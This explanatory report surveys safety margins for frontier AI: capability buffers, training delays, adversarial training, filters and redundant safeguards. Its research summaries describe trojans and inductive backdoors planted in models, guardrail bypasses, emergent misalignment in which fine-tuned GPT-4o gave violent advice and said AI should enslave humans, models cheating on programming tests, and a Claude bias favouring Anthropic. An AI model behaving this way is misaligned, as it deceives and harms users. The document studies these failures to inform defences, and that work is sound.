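Independent reviewers have found most of these policies weak on both measurable limits and unknown risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A policy that combined the companies' best practices would have scored 54%.

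Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. All of them scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a company will accept. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. This is a particular problem for buffers because a company that has not said where danger begins can raise the threshold while keeping its buffer the same size on paper.

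The scores may understate companies' efforts, because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written, and a company may search hard for unknown risks without promising to. Scoring also involved judgement, and the reviewers took their criteria from a framework that three of them had helped to write. The review predates Anthropic's rewrite of its policy in February 2026. Still, marking would have to be very harsh to produce near-zero scores for most of the 12 companies.

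A newer review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), suggests why the search is hard. It reports that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because what a model can do depends on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it. Prompts and tools can also shrink the buffer. If the imaginary company tests its model without tools, and a customer's software then doubles the length of task the model can complete, the fourfold buffer is only twofold for that customer.

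### How long a fourfold buffer lasts

A ladder rated for 100 kilograms has the same margin next year if nobody damages it. A buffer in an AI policy shrinks as models improve. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that the length of task models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. A fourfold buffer is two doublings:

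time left = doubling time × log₂(buffer) = 3.6 × log₂ 4 = 3.6 × 2 = 7.2 months

The imaginary company acts when its best model can do 20-hour tasks. If hacking ability grows at METR's pace, the company's models will manage 40-hour tasks after 3.6 months and reach the 80-hour threshold after about seven months. The company has until then to build and check the stronger safeguards.

The company will usually have less than seven months. If it tests every three months, a model may cross the 20-hour line just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, which leaves 4.2 months. With tests every six months, only 1.2 months would remain. Testers may also fail to draw out the model's full ability. If a model that scores 20 hours can really do 40, one of the two doublings has already happened. With that error and tests every three months, the company would have only 0.6 months, or less than three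 weeks.

The EU code tells developers to allow for both of these uncertainties, which together can use up nearly the whole buffer. A company that also wants a margin for dangers it hasn't thought of would have to add it on top.

If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, the company would need a sixteenfold buffer to keep the same seven months' notice. It would then have to restrict any model that could do five-hour tasks, even though most of those models might be harmless and useful. The company could accept those restrictions, or it could find ways to build safeguards faster, which would make the smaller buffer sufficient.

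The calculation also assumes steady progress. A jump from 15 hours to 90 between one model and the next would skip the buffer.

### Time as a margin

A company can also wait. Waiting doesn't require a threshold, and staff can spend the time on whatever problem turns up, so it looks like a promising kind of margin against risks that nobody has named.

Anthropic tried a version of this in late 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued that developers should slow down, though he called a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage on Anthropic's own delay. Although no incident had prompted it to do so, the company postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It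 mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

The delay was therefore meant to address two known problems. Any protection against an unknown problem would come from the extra weeks it gave staff and users to learn about existing models before a stronger one arrived.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

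The gap is so wide partly because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers can keep improving their methods, so the model they start training in January may be better than the one they would have started in November. According to Lifland, a different measure would delay automation longer. Anthropic has committed, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before it uses a new model to develop more capable ones. If it did so throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, the group's model predicts that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Unlike the one-time training delay, this wait would recur with every new model.

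Both figures for the training delay can be right, because they measure different things. The six weeks are the extra time Anthropic's security staff get before the new model's weights exist and can be stolen. For an unforeseen danger that arrives with general progress in AI, the two to three days are the better guide. Six weeks of security work will help against such a danger only if it involves stolen weights or something similar.

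The forecast is uncertain, and neither side is neutral. Anthropic competes with other developers and has reasons to present a short delay as a large sacrifice. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible and thinks many years of slowdown are necessary. The delay may also have effects outside a model of capabilities. Amodei has long argued that responsible practices at one company put pressure on others to copy them, and if several companies adopted such delays, the total effect could be larger.

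Competition makes it hard to rely on time as a margin. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of ability. In the current version, Anthropic commits to delays mainly when it has a clear lead or strong evidence that all its leading competitors have strong safety measures. It can still pause at other times, as it did in November, but outsiders can't count on it to do so.

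### Which surprises a buffer can cover

A buffer on one measured ability can protect against an unanticipated risk if the risk grows with that ability and becomes serious only after the company has acted. The safeguards the company adds must also reduce that risk.

Suppose the imaginary company never considered fraud. A criminal might use a model to set up fake businesses and run them for weeks, which takes long stretches of unsupervised work. A model capable of this would probably have already crossed the 20-hour line for hacking tasks, so the company would have restricted access to it, and most fraudsters would be unable to use it. But if the company had responded to the 20-hour result by filtering hacking instructions, fraudsters could still have used the model.

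Abilities that seem separate sometimes improve together. OpenAI's tests of Astra showed large advances in both hacking and agentic coding, which is programming that a model does largely by itself. A threshold for one could therefore give some warning about the other. It is much less clear that a threshold for hacking would give warning of an ability such as manipulation.

Some harms require little of the ability that a buffer measures. A model can give persuasive bad advice in a two-minute conversation, which would not trigger a buffer measured in hours of hacking. Other harms depend on what a model tends to do rather than on what it can do. The models that gave malicious advice after training on insecure code had not become more capable, so a test of ability would not have detected the change. A small flaw in a model far below every threshold could also cause widespread harm if hundreds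 of millions of people used the model.

The EU code gives developers some room to address these cases. They may include a model's tendencies in their tiers, and the code lists the number of users as a possible source of risk. But a developer has to suspect a tendency before it can define a tier for it.

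## Whether AI models trained against known attacks resist unfamiliar ones

A company whose model has come close to a capability threshold needs stronger safeguards. One option is more adversarial training, in which developers attack the model and train it on the attacks that work. Researchers developed much of this method on programs that recognise pictures. Suppose a program correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An attacker searches for a change to the photograph, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the program answer "cat". The developer runs the same search, gives the program the altered photograph with the label "dog", and adjusts it until it answers correctly. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's settings θ to

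minimise Σ max loss(model(x + δ), y)

where x is a picture, y is its correct label and δ is the attacker's change, up to some permitted size. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the answer is. The attacker picks the worst δ for each picture, and the developer makes the sum of these worst cases as small as possible.

Adversarial training offers the closest thing to a controlled experiment on incidental protection. AI researchers can train dozens of copies of a model, each against one attack, and then test every copy with attacks left out of its training. Engineers, by contrast, could only calculate what the Oklahoma City bomb would have done to a stronger building. The researchers know all the attacks in advance, so the tests don't include dangers that nobody anticipated, but they still show how far protection against one danger extends to others.

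### Training on one attack and testing with others

In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained 48 image classifiers against eight kinds of attack at various strengths. The classifiers sorted photographs into 100 categories. Two of the attacks were standard. A per-pixel attack can alter every pixel, but each only slightly. A total-change attack is limited only in the overall size of its change, so it can alter a few pixels a lot.

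The researchers tested classifiers trained on the two standard attacks against the other six, which served as the unfamiliar ones. One of the six was closely related mathematically to the standard attacks. The others warped the picture, exploited JPEG compression, or added fog, snow or patterned noise that a computer had adjusted to cause mistakes.

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so the researchers scored each classifier against the best results from training on that very attack:

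score = 100 × (classifier's accuracy ÷ best accuracy after training on that attack)

The score is the tested classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of specially trained classifiers, with each accuracy totaled over six strengths of the attack. If the specially trained classifiers average 60% and the tested one averages 30%, the tested one scores 50.

| Training | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Score against the training attack | Average score against six unfamiliar attacks |
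|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | – | 14.0 |
| Per-pixel attack, mild | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| Per-pixel attack, eight times stronger | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| Total-change attack | 76.8% | 88.5 | 50.7 |

Training on the total-change attack closed about 43% of the gap between an undefended classifier and specially trained ones. Kang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give little robustness to unforeseen attacks. That seems a little too strong for total-change training, which more than tripled the average score, but fair for per-pixel training, the most popular defence at the time.

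In the two per-pixel rows, stronger training raised the score against the training attack from 72 to 88 but lowered the average against unfamiliar attacks from 42 to 32. The extra training had apparently fitted the model to the particular distortions it saw. A developer who tested only with per-pixel attacks would have chosen the classifier that was weaker against unfamiliar attacks.

It was also hard to predict which attacks the protection would cover. Total-change training helped considerably against warping, snow and patterned noise, which look nothing like the changes in training, but not against fog. FEMA's engineers had a physical reason to expect earthquake strengthening to help against a bomb. By contrast, someone judging these attacks by appearance would probably have expected protection against snow to extend to fog.

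Adding a second attack to the training hardly helped. Joint training on both standard attacks took twice the computation and raised the best average from 50.7 to 50.9. AugMix, which uses no attacker and instead mixes random distortions of the training pictures, raised another classifier's average from 13.2 to 23.2. AugMix gave much less protection, but it slightly raised that classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, whereas total-change training lowered the accuracy of the classifier in the table by about ten percentage points.

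### A condition for protection to carry over

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, worked out when training a model on one set of attacks limits the damage from a wider set. They define an unforeseen attacker as one who can use every attack in the training set and at least one other.

Their argument divides a classifier into two parts. One part, h, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features, and the other turns the features into an answer. The important quantity is the variation, which measures how far an attacker can move the features:

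V(h, T) = average over pictures of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

Here x₁ and x₂ are any two versions of the same picture that the attacker can produce, and the bars measure the distance between their features. If L is the expected loss under the worst attack in a set, then

L(T) − L(S) ≤ ρ × σ × V(h, T)

The constant σ limits how sharply the answer can change with the features, and ρ limits how sharply the loss can change with the answer. A new attack that can barely change the features can therefore do little extra harm.

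A developer cannot measure V(h, T), the variation under unfamiliar attacks T, without knowing what those attacks are. The developer can measure V(h, S), the variation under known attacks S, so protection carries over if some rule limits the variation under T based on the variation under S. Dai and colleagues call this rule an expansion function, and the limit it sets must shrink to zero as the variation under S does. Suppose the limit is three times the variation under S. If the variation under S is 0.2, the variation under T is at most 0.6. Halving the variation under S lowers that limit to 0.3, even though the developer has never seen the new attacks.

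Such a rule doesn't always exist. If S contains only unaltered pictures, the variation under S is zero for every model, even a fragile one, so the developer can't use it to learn anything about T. The rule does exist in the simple case where the features are a linear function of the picture. Doubling a change to the picture then doubles its effect on the features, so the response to small changes limits the response to larger ones. The proof covers attacks with standard limits on size and assumes that the features aren't vastly more sensitive in some directions than in others.

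Neural networks are not linear, and Dai and colleagues say it is unclear whether the rule exists for them in general. They measured 315 saved versions of small classifiers for each of two training attacks, and a straight line with a fairly gentle slope bounded the variation under the wider sets they tried. But they needed the wider attacks to draw that line. A developer facing an unknown attack can reduce the variation under S and hope that a similar line applies.

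The theory led Dai and colleagues to a better training method, which adds a penalty for variation to ordinary adversarial training. In one case, they trained a classifier on total-change attacks and tested it with an unfamiliar attack that shifts pixels to slightly different positions. The penalty raised accuracy against this attack from 0.8% to 34.4%, but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 88.5% to 85.2%. When the attacker could choose whichever of several attacks worked best on each picture, accuracy rose from 0.3% to only 11.8%, so the classifier still failed on nearly nine pictures in ten.

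### Training on disturbed internal states

The search in ordinary adversarial training covers only the kinds of input that the developer thinks of. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried to avoid this limit by attacking the model's internal state. An AI model works in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. Latent adversarial training changes these numbers and leaves the picture or text alone:

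1. The developer feeds in an ordinary example, and the early layers turn it into internal numbers.
2. A search finds a small change to the numbers that makes the remaining layers answer as badly as possible.
3. The developer adjusts the model so that it gives the right answer despite the change.
4. The developer repeats the process with other examples.

If f stands for the early layers and g for the rest, the method replaces loss(g(f(x + δ)), y) with loss(g(f(x) + δ), y). The attacker adds δ to the output of the early layers instead of to the input.

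The method might protect against unfamiliar attacks because many different inputs may cause harm through the same internal state. For example, a model might give dangerous advice whenever it treats a request as fiction. A developer could never list all the stories that might have this effect, but the search in step 2 might find the internal pattern they all produce. However, some of the disturbed states may never arise from a real input, and training against those is wasted.

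Casper and colleagues tested the method on attacks and on trojans. A trojan is a hidden response that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data, such as giving a wrong label whenever a picture contains a certain patch, called the trigger. They planted eight trojans in each model, then trained it further with several methods on clean data that contained none of the triggers.

Latent training did best on pictures. It improved the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary pictures and accuracy under 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. It was also 68% better at removing trojans triggered by a patch, but only 1.5% better when the trigger was a natural feature of the picture.

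The results for text were weaker. Latent training had an advantage of about 1% on a program that detects descriptions of injuries. With Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from Meta, latent training removed trojans better on one dataset, and ordinary adversarial training removed them better on the other. Under some settings, every method made the trojans harder to remove, even though the training data were clean.

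Ordinary adversarial training also made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to the unfamiliar attacks, whereas the table above shows an improvement. Casper and colleagues see no contradiction, because some of their own training runs did improve resistance. The benefit may therefore depend on details such as the strength and length of the training, which a developer can't tune against an attack nobody has seen.

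Their largest model had 7 billion parameters, and they did not test jailbreaks, so the results provide little direct evidence about the large commercial models of 2026. For those models, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites evidence that attackers who know a defence can bypass most existing guardrails.

### Filters and safety training across subjects

Commercial developers also use filters that each cover one subject. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation (using one model's output to train another) to a less capable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

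Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how the company builds such a filter. Staff write rules about which biology requests to block and which to allow, create training examples from the rules, and train a smaller AI model to tell the two apart. Anthropic deliberately had the filter block almost all biology requests at first, because letting a weapons request through could contribute to a catastrophe, while blocking a harmless one only sent the user to a weaker model. It uses the term "safety margin" for the requests it blocks even though they are very likely harmless.

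This margin can protect against an unanticipated danger within biology. If someone had found a new way to misuse a common laboratory method in July 2026, the filter would probably have blocked questions about it, even if no rule mentioned that misuse. In August, Anthropic narrowed the filter, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 now answers questions about symptoms and laboratory results but still sends questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model. The filter would still cover a new danger in one of those fields, but a danger that resembled an everyday health question would now be more likely to get through. Keeping the broader filter would have meant worse answers for many people with ordinary medical questions.

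The filter is designed to respond only to biology. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the two products as the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic relaxes the biology safeguards for vetted scientists under one programme and plans to relax the hacking safeguards under another. Its ability to remove one without the other suggests that neither gives much protection in the other's subject.

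Safety training might carry over more widely because it changes the model itself, but the system card gives mixed evidence. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model so far on an outside test of hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. It refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models, but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often. These results show that a good score on one safety test is a poor guide to scores on the others. They can't show whether progress on one kind of safety caused or prevented progress on another, because these were ordinary pre-release tests and many things had changed since earlier models.

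A list of forbidden subjects would also miss some of the subtler failures of safety-trained models. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which Claude estimated how likely the AI investment bubble was to burst. Claude gave lower estimates if the user mentioned that they might invest in Anthropic, but not if the user mentioned Google or OpenAI. A weapons filter wouldn't detect a bias like this, and users who expect an objective answer probably wouldn't notice it either.

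### Bad behaviour that spreads from narrow training

Narrow training can affect a model's behavior much more broadly than developers want. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained on insecure code also gave malicious advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it acts against what its developers or users want, for instance by deceiving them.

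In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The trained model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of questions unrelated to code. For example, it claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it gave violent advice to a user who was tired of their husband. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

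The security flaws alone didn't cause the change. The same insecure code did not produce similar misbehaviour when the user in the training examples asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a lesson. Secure code didn't produce it either. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the answers matters. A model trained to insert flaws into a user's program without saying so may be learning something more general about how to treat people.

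The insecure-code models usually still refused openly harmful requests, so their safety training against such requests had largely survived. But that training did not stop them from volunteering harmful advice in response to innocent questions. The researchers also trained other models to accept harmful requests, and those models complied but did not become broadly misaligned.

Some evidence suggests that earlier safety training helped a little. Betley and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the same insecure code. The version with no prior training as an assistant became misaligned more often than the finished assistant. They caution that this difference may not hold for other models and settings. The result would be consistent with safety training protecting against a problem it wasn't designed to prevent, but training as an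 assistant covers much more than safety.

Exact rates of misalignment also call for some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that scoring the same answers with a different judge or cut-off changes the rates substantially, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but varies from question to question.

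Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, made a training set for each combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries). They trained models on bad examples from one combination at a time and tested them on all twelve. Misalignment spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model that had learned to give bad medical advice was more likely to give bad financial advice than to write bad medical summaries. A safety team that sorted its tests only by subject could easily miss this pattern.

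Researchers still disagree about why misbehaviour learned in one subject spreads so far into others. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al.) found that a model can learn to misbehave in one subject only, but that general misbehaviour fits the training data better and is more stable. Training therefore tends to produce general misbehaviour unless the developer adds a penalty against it.

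*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread of misalignment to a small group of internal features that the model had before the harmful training. The researchers call this group a persona subspace because it seems to govern what character the model adopts. Removing it from the model's internal activity throughout training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to an untouched model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

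Four unrelated kinds of bad training data all worked through this same group of features. A safeguard that blocks these features might therefore also stop the spread from bad data that nobody had screened for. It would protect only against harm that works through these features, so a model could still learn to write insecure code.

### Whether good behaviour spreads as far

A small amount of good training might improve a model's general behaviour, since a small amount of bad training can spoil it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this in 2026 with 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations to test these traits in 12 fields, and each conversation had criteria for marking the answers. The researchers then trained a model by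 reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely, using these conversations for 5% of the training. A comparison model received the same amount of training on standard data alone.

The model with trait training did better on 44 of 53 safety and helpfulness tests that others had built independently, and its scores were 9.1 percentage points higher on average. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

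The researchers also trained a model on the traits in conversations about health alone. It improved on 17 of 19 tests outside health. One test checks whether the model cheats when given impossible programming tasks. The health-trained model scored 0.40 out of 1 for not cheating, compared with 0.14 for the comparison model, even though the health training had not rewarded honest programming. On questions from the work on emergent misalignment, however, the gain was only 3.7 points and could easily have been chance.

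The researchers checked several other explanations for the gains. The gains disappeared when they kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead, so the conversations alone had not produced them. The trait-trained model refused more often on the safety tests, in 24% of answers against 13% for the comparison model. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at questions that both models had answered, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests. It may also have behaved better because it recognised some of the tests. It improved on 14 of 16 tests that drew on real use of OpenAI's products, but by an average of only 3.6 points. This smaller gain is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

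These results are strong evidence of incidental protection against known kinds of failure, but weaker evidence of protection against unanticipated ones, because someone had thought of every failure tested. Jagadeesh and colleagues also point out that honest programming and honest medical advice may depend on the same underlying tendency. If so, the training should help with unforeseen kinds of dishonesty, but there is less reason to expect it to help with failures unrelated to honesty or the other traits.

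The trait training also seemed to protect against later harmful training. The researchers trained both the trait-trained model and a model that had not been through reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. Both became much worse at health questions. On broader questions about AI behaviour, the trait-trained model's score fell by 0.07 and the other model's by 0.46. This looks like a safety margin against emergent misalignment, but the comparison doesn't show whether the traits provided it, since any long period of reinforcement learning might have had a similar effect.

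Teaching a model why it should behave well may help it more in unfamiliar situations than showing it examples. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), in which Kutasov and colleagues found that documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved results on unseen tests more than demonstrations alone.

It is hard to say whether good behaviour spreads as far as bad, because the experiments use different models and measures. Askin and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They made their models misaligned, then trained them on good examples from a single combination of subject and task. Almost any combination reduced misalignment to nearly zero, whichever task had caused it, so in this experiment the effect of the good examples spread more evenly than the misalignment had. But the models had been well behaved to begin with, and restoring old behaviour may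 be easier than teaching something new.

Smaller experiments have had mixed results. In a Harvard course project, *Some generalizations of emergent misalignment*, students trained models on good answers about bioethics, and the models then gave better answers about environmental policy, though the students call the result preliminary. *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors* describes a model trained only on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in *Terminator 2*. When the researchers told it that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. None of its training examples contained those goals, so checking every example would not have revealed the problem.

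## Redundant safeguards and the failures they share

Developers seldom rely on safety training alone. They also put filters, monitors and access limits around the model, so that one safeguard can catch what another misses. This approach, called defence in depth, looks well suited to unanticipated risks because a backup can work no matter why the first safeguard failed, as long as the same cause does not disable both.

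### What one shared cause does to the odds

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use a simple calculation to show why combining safeguards is attractive. In their example, ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time, and harm occurs only if all ten fail at once. The chance of harm is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the safeguards fail independently, but it is still 10% if they always fail together, because nine of the ten then add no protection.

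Real safeguards usually fall somewhere in between. Engineers commonly handle this with the beta-factor model of common-cause failure, which divides each safeguard's failures into two parts. A fraction β comes from a cause that disables every safeguard at once, and the rest happen independently. If q is the chance that one safeguard fails and n is the number of safeguards, then

chance that all fail ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

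The first term is the shared cause and the second is coincidence. With q at 10% and β also at 10%, the sums are:

| Safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1% + 0.81% = 1.81% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% + 0.07% = 1.07% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1% + almost nothing = 1.00% |

The second safeguard cuts the risk from 10% to under 2%, but the fourth through tenth together remove less than a tenth of a percentage point. Assuming that the safeguards fail independently would understate the risk of all ten failing by a factor of 100 million. It would be better to stop at three and work on the shared cause of failure. If β falls to 5%, three safeguards fail together only 0.59% of the time, which is less often than ten safeguards do with the old β.

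Engineers estimate β from records of past failures, so the estimate can include causes nobody had thought of, provided they have already happened. Nuclear plants have decades of such records, and their risk assessments use refined versions of the model in which a shared cause may disable some units and spare others. A developer with a new combination of AI safeguards has no comparable history. Even a long history can omit a cause that later disables the safeguards, such as the tsunami that flooded backup generators at Fukushima in 2011.

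### How much redundancy is worth buying

Redundancy costs money, and its value depends on how often parts fail for reasons outside the designer's calculations. Beck, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues (2025) model this in *On the Dependency Between Optimal Redundancy and Optimal Inspection of Structural Systems*. In their simple model, a load S hangs from a bar held up by n elements that share the load equally. When one element breaks, the others take over its share.

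How much the group can carry depends on how its elements fail. A brittle element snaps and then carries nothing, while a ductile one stretches and goes on carrying its maximum. If R₁ is the strength of the weakest element, R₂ that of the next weakest, and so on, then

brittle capacity = the largest of nR₁, (n − 1)R₂, …, Rₙ

ductile capacity = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Suppose three rods can hold 6, 12 and 14 kilonewtons. If they are brittle and share the load equally, the weakest snaps at a total load of 3 × 6 = 18 kilonewtons, but the other two can then carry 2 × 12 = 24, which is the group's capacity. Ductile rods of the same strengths could carry 6 + 12 + 14 = 32.

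Structural calculations often go no further than the chance that an unusually heavy load meets unusually weak material. Beck and colleagues think that well-built and well-maintained structures rarely fail this way. They therefore add a rate, λ_L, at which something else removes any given element: an abnormal load, a kind of failure nobody anticipated, or a gross error that got past the checks. The damage stays until the next inspection, which on average is half the inspection interval T away. If λ_S is the number of load events per year, the structure has two yearly rates of collapse:

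while intact: λ_S × P(S > capacity of n elements)

while damaged: λ_S × nλ_L × T/2 × P(S > capacity of n − 1 elements)

If λ is the sum of the two rates, the chance of collapse over t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

A hypothetical structure has four elements, and unforeseen events remove each one once a century on average. Inspectors come every two years, so a lost element goes unrepaired for one year on average. One heavy load arrives per year, with a 0.1% chance of bringing down the intact structure and a 5% chance of bringing down the damaged one. The collapse rate is 0.001 a year for the intact structure, and damage adds 1 × 0.04 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.002 a year, so unforeseen losses account for two-thirds of the risk. The chance of collapse within 50 years is about 14%. Yearly inspections would lower it to about 10%, and without any unforeseen losses it would be about 5%.

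Beck and colleagues then looked for the cheapest combination of elements and inspections, counting the cost of materials, inspections and a possible collapse. They held the undamaged structure's reliability constant so that adding elements would not simply make it stronger. With brittle elements, a higher rate of unforeseen loss justified more elements and more inspections. With ductile elements, it still justified more inspections, but fewer elements. The paper's abstract states the brittle result as if it were general. One likely reason for using fewer ductile elements is that each additional element is another one to lose, which is why n appears in the damaged rate. Overall, ductile designs still had more elements and fewer inspections than brittle ones.

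The elements may also have similar strengths, for instance because they come from the same batch of steel. For brittle elements, this made little difference until the correlation between their strengths reached 0.9, at which point the best design had more elements and fewer inspections. For ductile elements, rising correlation favoured fewer elements and more inspections. This makes sense because a strong ductile element can make up for a weak one only if the elements aren't all weak together.

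Earlier studies cited by Beck and colleagues found that λ_L has the most influence on whether redundancy is worthwhile. It is hard to specify because it partly represents unidentified dangers, though engineers could estimate it from how often similar structures have lost a part for any reason. A more serious limitation is that the model removes only one element at a time. It accounts for elements that are similar in strength, but not for a single event that removes several.

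### Three hydraulic systems and one engine

Such an event brought down United Airlines flight 232, a DC-10 with three engines, on 19 July 1989. DC-10 pilots used hydraulic pressure to move the surfaces that steer the aircraft and had no manual alternative. Three hydraulic systems each drew power from a different engine, and the aircraft could fly and land with any one of them. The *Aircraft Accident Report* (1990) by the NTSB, the American agency that investigates air crashes, describes further backups. Every system had a reserve pump, two more pumps could pass power between systems without mixing their fluid, and the crew could lower a small generator into the airstream to drive another pump. The designers had also kept the pipes apart and routed some away from where pieces of a broken engine might fly.

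About an hour after the aircraft left Denver, the fan disk in its tail engine burst. Fragments cut the pipes of two hydraulic systems in the right side of the tail. The third system had its pumps on the tail engine, directly below the fan, and lost them in the same burst. Within about a minute the control surfaces stopped responding. The crew steered by varying the power of the two remaining engines and reached the airport at Sioux City, Iowa, but crashed on landing. Of the 296 people aboard, 112 died, one of them a month later.

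The disk burst because a fatigue crack had grown from a flaw left in its titanium during manufacture. The designers had anticipated flying fragments, but the NTSB found that the pattern and energy of these fragments exceeded what the aircraft was protected against. The manufacturer, the airline and the aviation regulator had all considered the loss of all three hydraulic systems too unlikely to need an emergency procedure. That judgement would have been reasonable if the systems could fail only separately. But the tail's control surfaces drew on all three systems for redundancy, so pipes from all three had to run close to the tail engine, where one accident could damage them all.

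After the crash, the regulator required a change that would keep fluid in one hydraulic system if its pipes in the tail broke. The NTSB judged that this would leave pilots some control after a similar burst in the tail engine, but would add no margin if a wing engine failed and damaged the hydraulics. An industry task force looked more broadly for other ways to control an airliner that has lost all its normal systems, "regardless of the probability of such loss".

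### Lifeboats for an unsinkable ship

Hansson gives a reason to ignore the probability in such cases. In his example, a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated chance of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per expected life saved, and the same money would save far more people elsewhere. He argues that a good engineer should fit the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous. The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. Hansson attributes this to the belief that it could not sink, though the rules of the time also required too few lifeboats.

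A rough calculation shows how much a possible mistake can matter. Suppose the shipbuilder puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 10 million. The engineer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this figure rests on a serious error. If it does, the ship has a 1 in 10 chance of sinking. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a thousand times the shipbuilder's figure, and the cost of the lifeboats drops to about $1 million per life saved. Hansson would probably object to the invented 1 in 1,000 figure, since he doubts that anyone can assign meaningful probabilities to such errors. But the example suggests that cost-benefit analysis can support lifeboats too, once the analyst includes the chance of being wrong.

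Any safety calculation may be wrong, but that can't justify every extra safeguard, because no ship can carry unlimited safety equipment. It is a much stronger reason to add lifeboats than to add another watertight compartment. Lifeboats help after a collision, a storm or a mistake in the design of the hull, provided there is time to launch them. On a ship with sixteen watertight compartments, a seventeenth would depend on the same assumptions about flooding as the others.

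Sweden plans to seal its nuclear waste in copper canisters, pack clay around them and bury everything in deep rock. Hansson notes that ordinary risk calculations would not require all of these barriers. The extra ones are there in case the copper fails for a reason that nobody included in those calculations. Such a reason would have to be very unusual to make the clay and the rock fail too.

### When another safeguard adds a danger

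In the beta-factor model, an additional safeguard may be useless but can't do harm. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, argued in 2004 that in practice it can. His paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, responded to calls for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Sagan described three ways in which extra guards could reduce security:

- Common-mode error: the new guard may cause a failure that defeats the other protections too, for instance by helping thieves from the inside.
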